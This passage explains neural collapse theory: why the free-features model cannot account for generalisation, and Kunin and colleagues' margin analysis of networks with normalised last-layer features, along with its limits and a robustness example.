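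Because the inputs play no role in the model, its free features would collapse in the same way if the labels were random, so it can't explain why a network does well on new images. Measurements also show no simple link between collapse and performance on new images. According to *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test images. The paper also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data goes with worse performance on test data or on a new task.

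Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, brought the earlier weights back in. They considered networks that apply layer normalisation to the last hidden layer, which gives every feature vector an average entry of zero and a length of 1. Growing the earlier weights can no longer make the features longer, so only the last layer can scale up the output. Gradient flow then leads to a KKT point of a margin problem over all the weights, but one whose objective contains only the last layer:

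minimise Σ‖w_k‖² + ‖b‖² subject to every image's correct class outscoring every other class by at least 1,

where b holds the intercepts.

Kunin and colleagues prove that every global optimum of this problem is a neural collapse solution if the network can give the training images any normalised features and has at least as many features as classes. For given weights, the best unit feature vector for class k points toward w_k from the nearest mixture of the other classes' weight vectors, and its margin is the distance between that mixture and w_k. The shortest weight vectors that keep all these distances at 1 or more form a regular simplex.

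The classes don't have to be balanced, since each needs only one example. An extra image adds nothing to the objective because its features have a fixed length. For the same reason, deep heads lose their low-rank advantage if the normalisation comes just before the last layer. The norms of the earlier layers then no longer affect the objective, and collapse is the best solution at any depth. Kunin and colleagues note that all the networks in the 2020 study used normalisation, which may be another reason collapse was so common there.

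The theorem assumes that the suitably rescaled weights converge, and it guarantees only a KKT point, which might not be collapsed. The expressivity condition again allows the network to ignore what the images look like. With a finite step size, the norm of the weights before a normalisation layer grows steadily, whereas under gradient flow it stays constant.

Minimising the norm of only some weights can also make a classifier less robust. Kunin and colleagues analysed a linear classifier that separates two balls centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 1. Some of its coefficients are single weights and the others are products of several weights. In the limit, training minimises the norm of the single weights alone. If each ball has radius 0.51 and the part of μ in the coordinates with product coefficients has length 0.5, the best boundary is 0.49 from the balls, but by their formula the boundary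 that training approaches is only about 0.15 from them.
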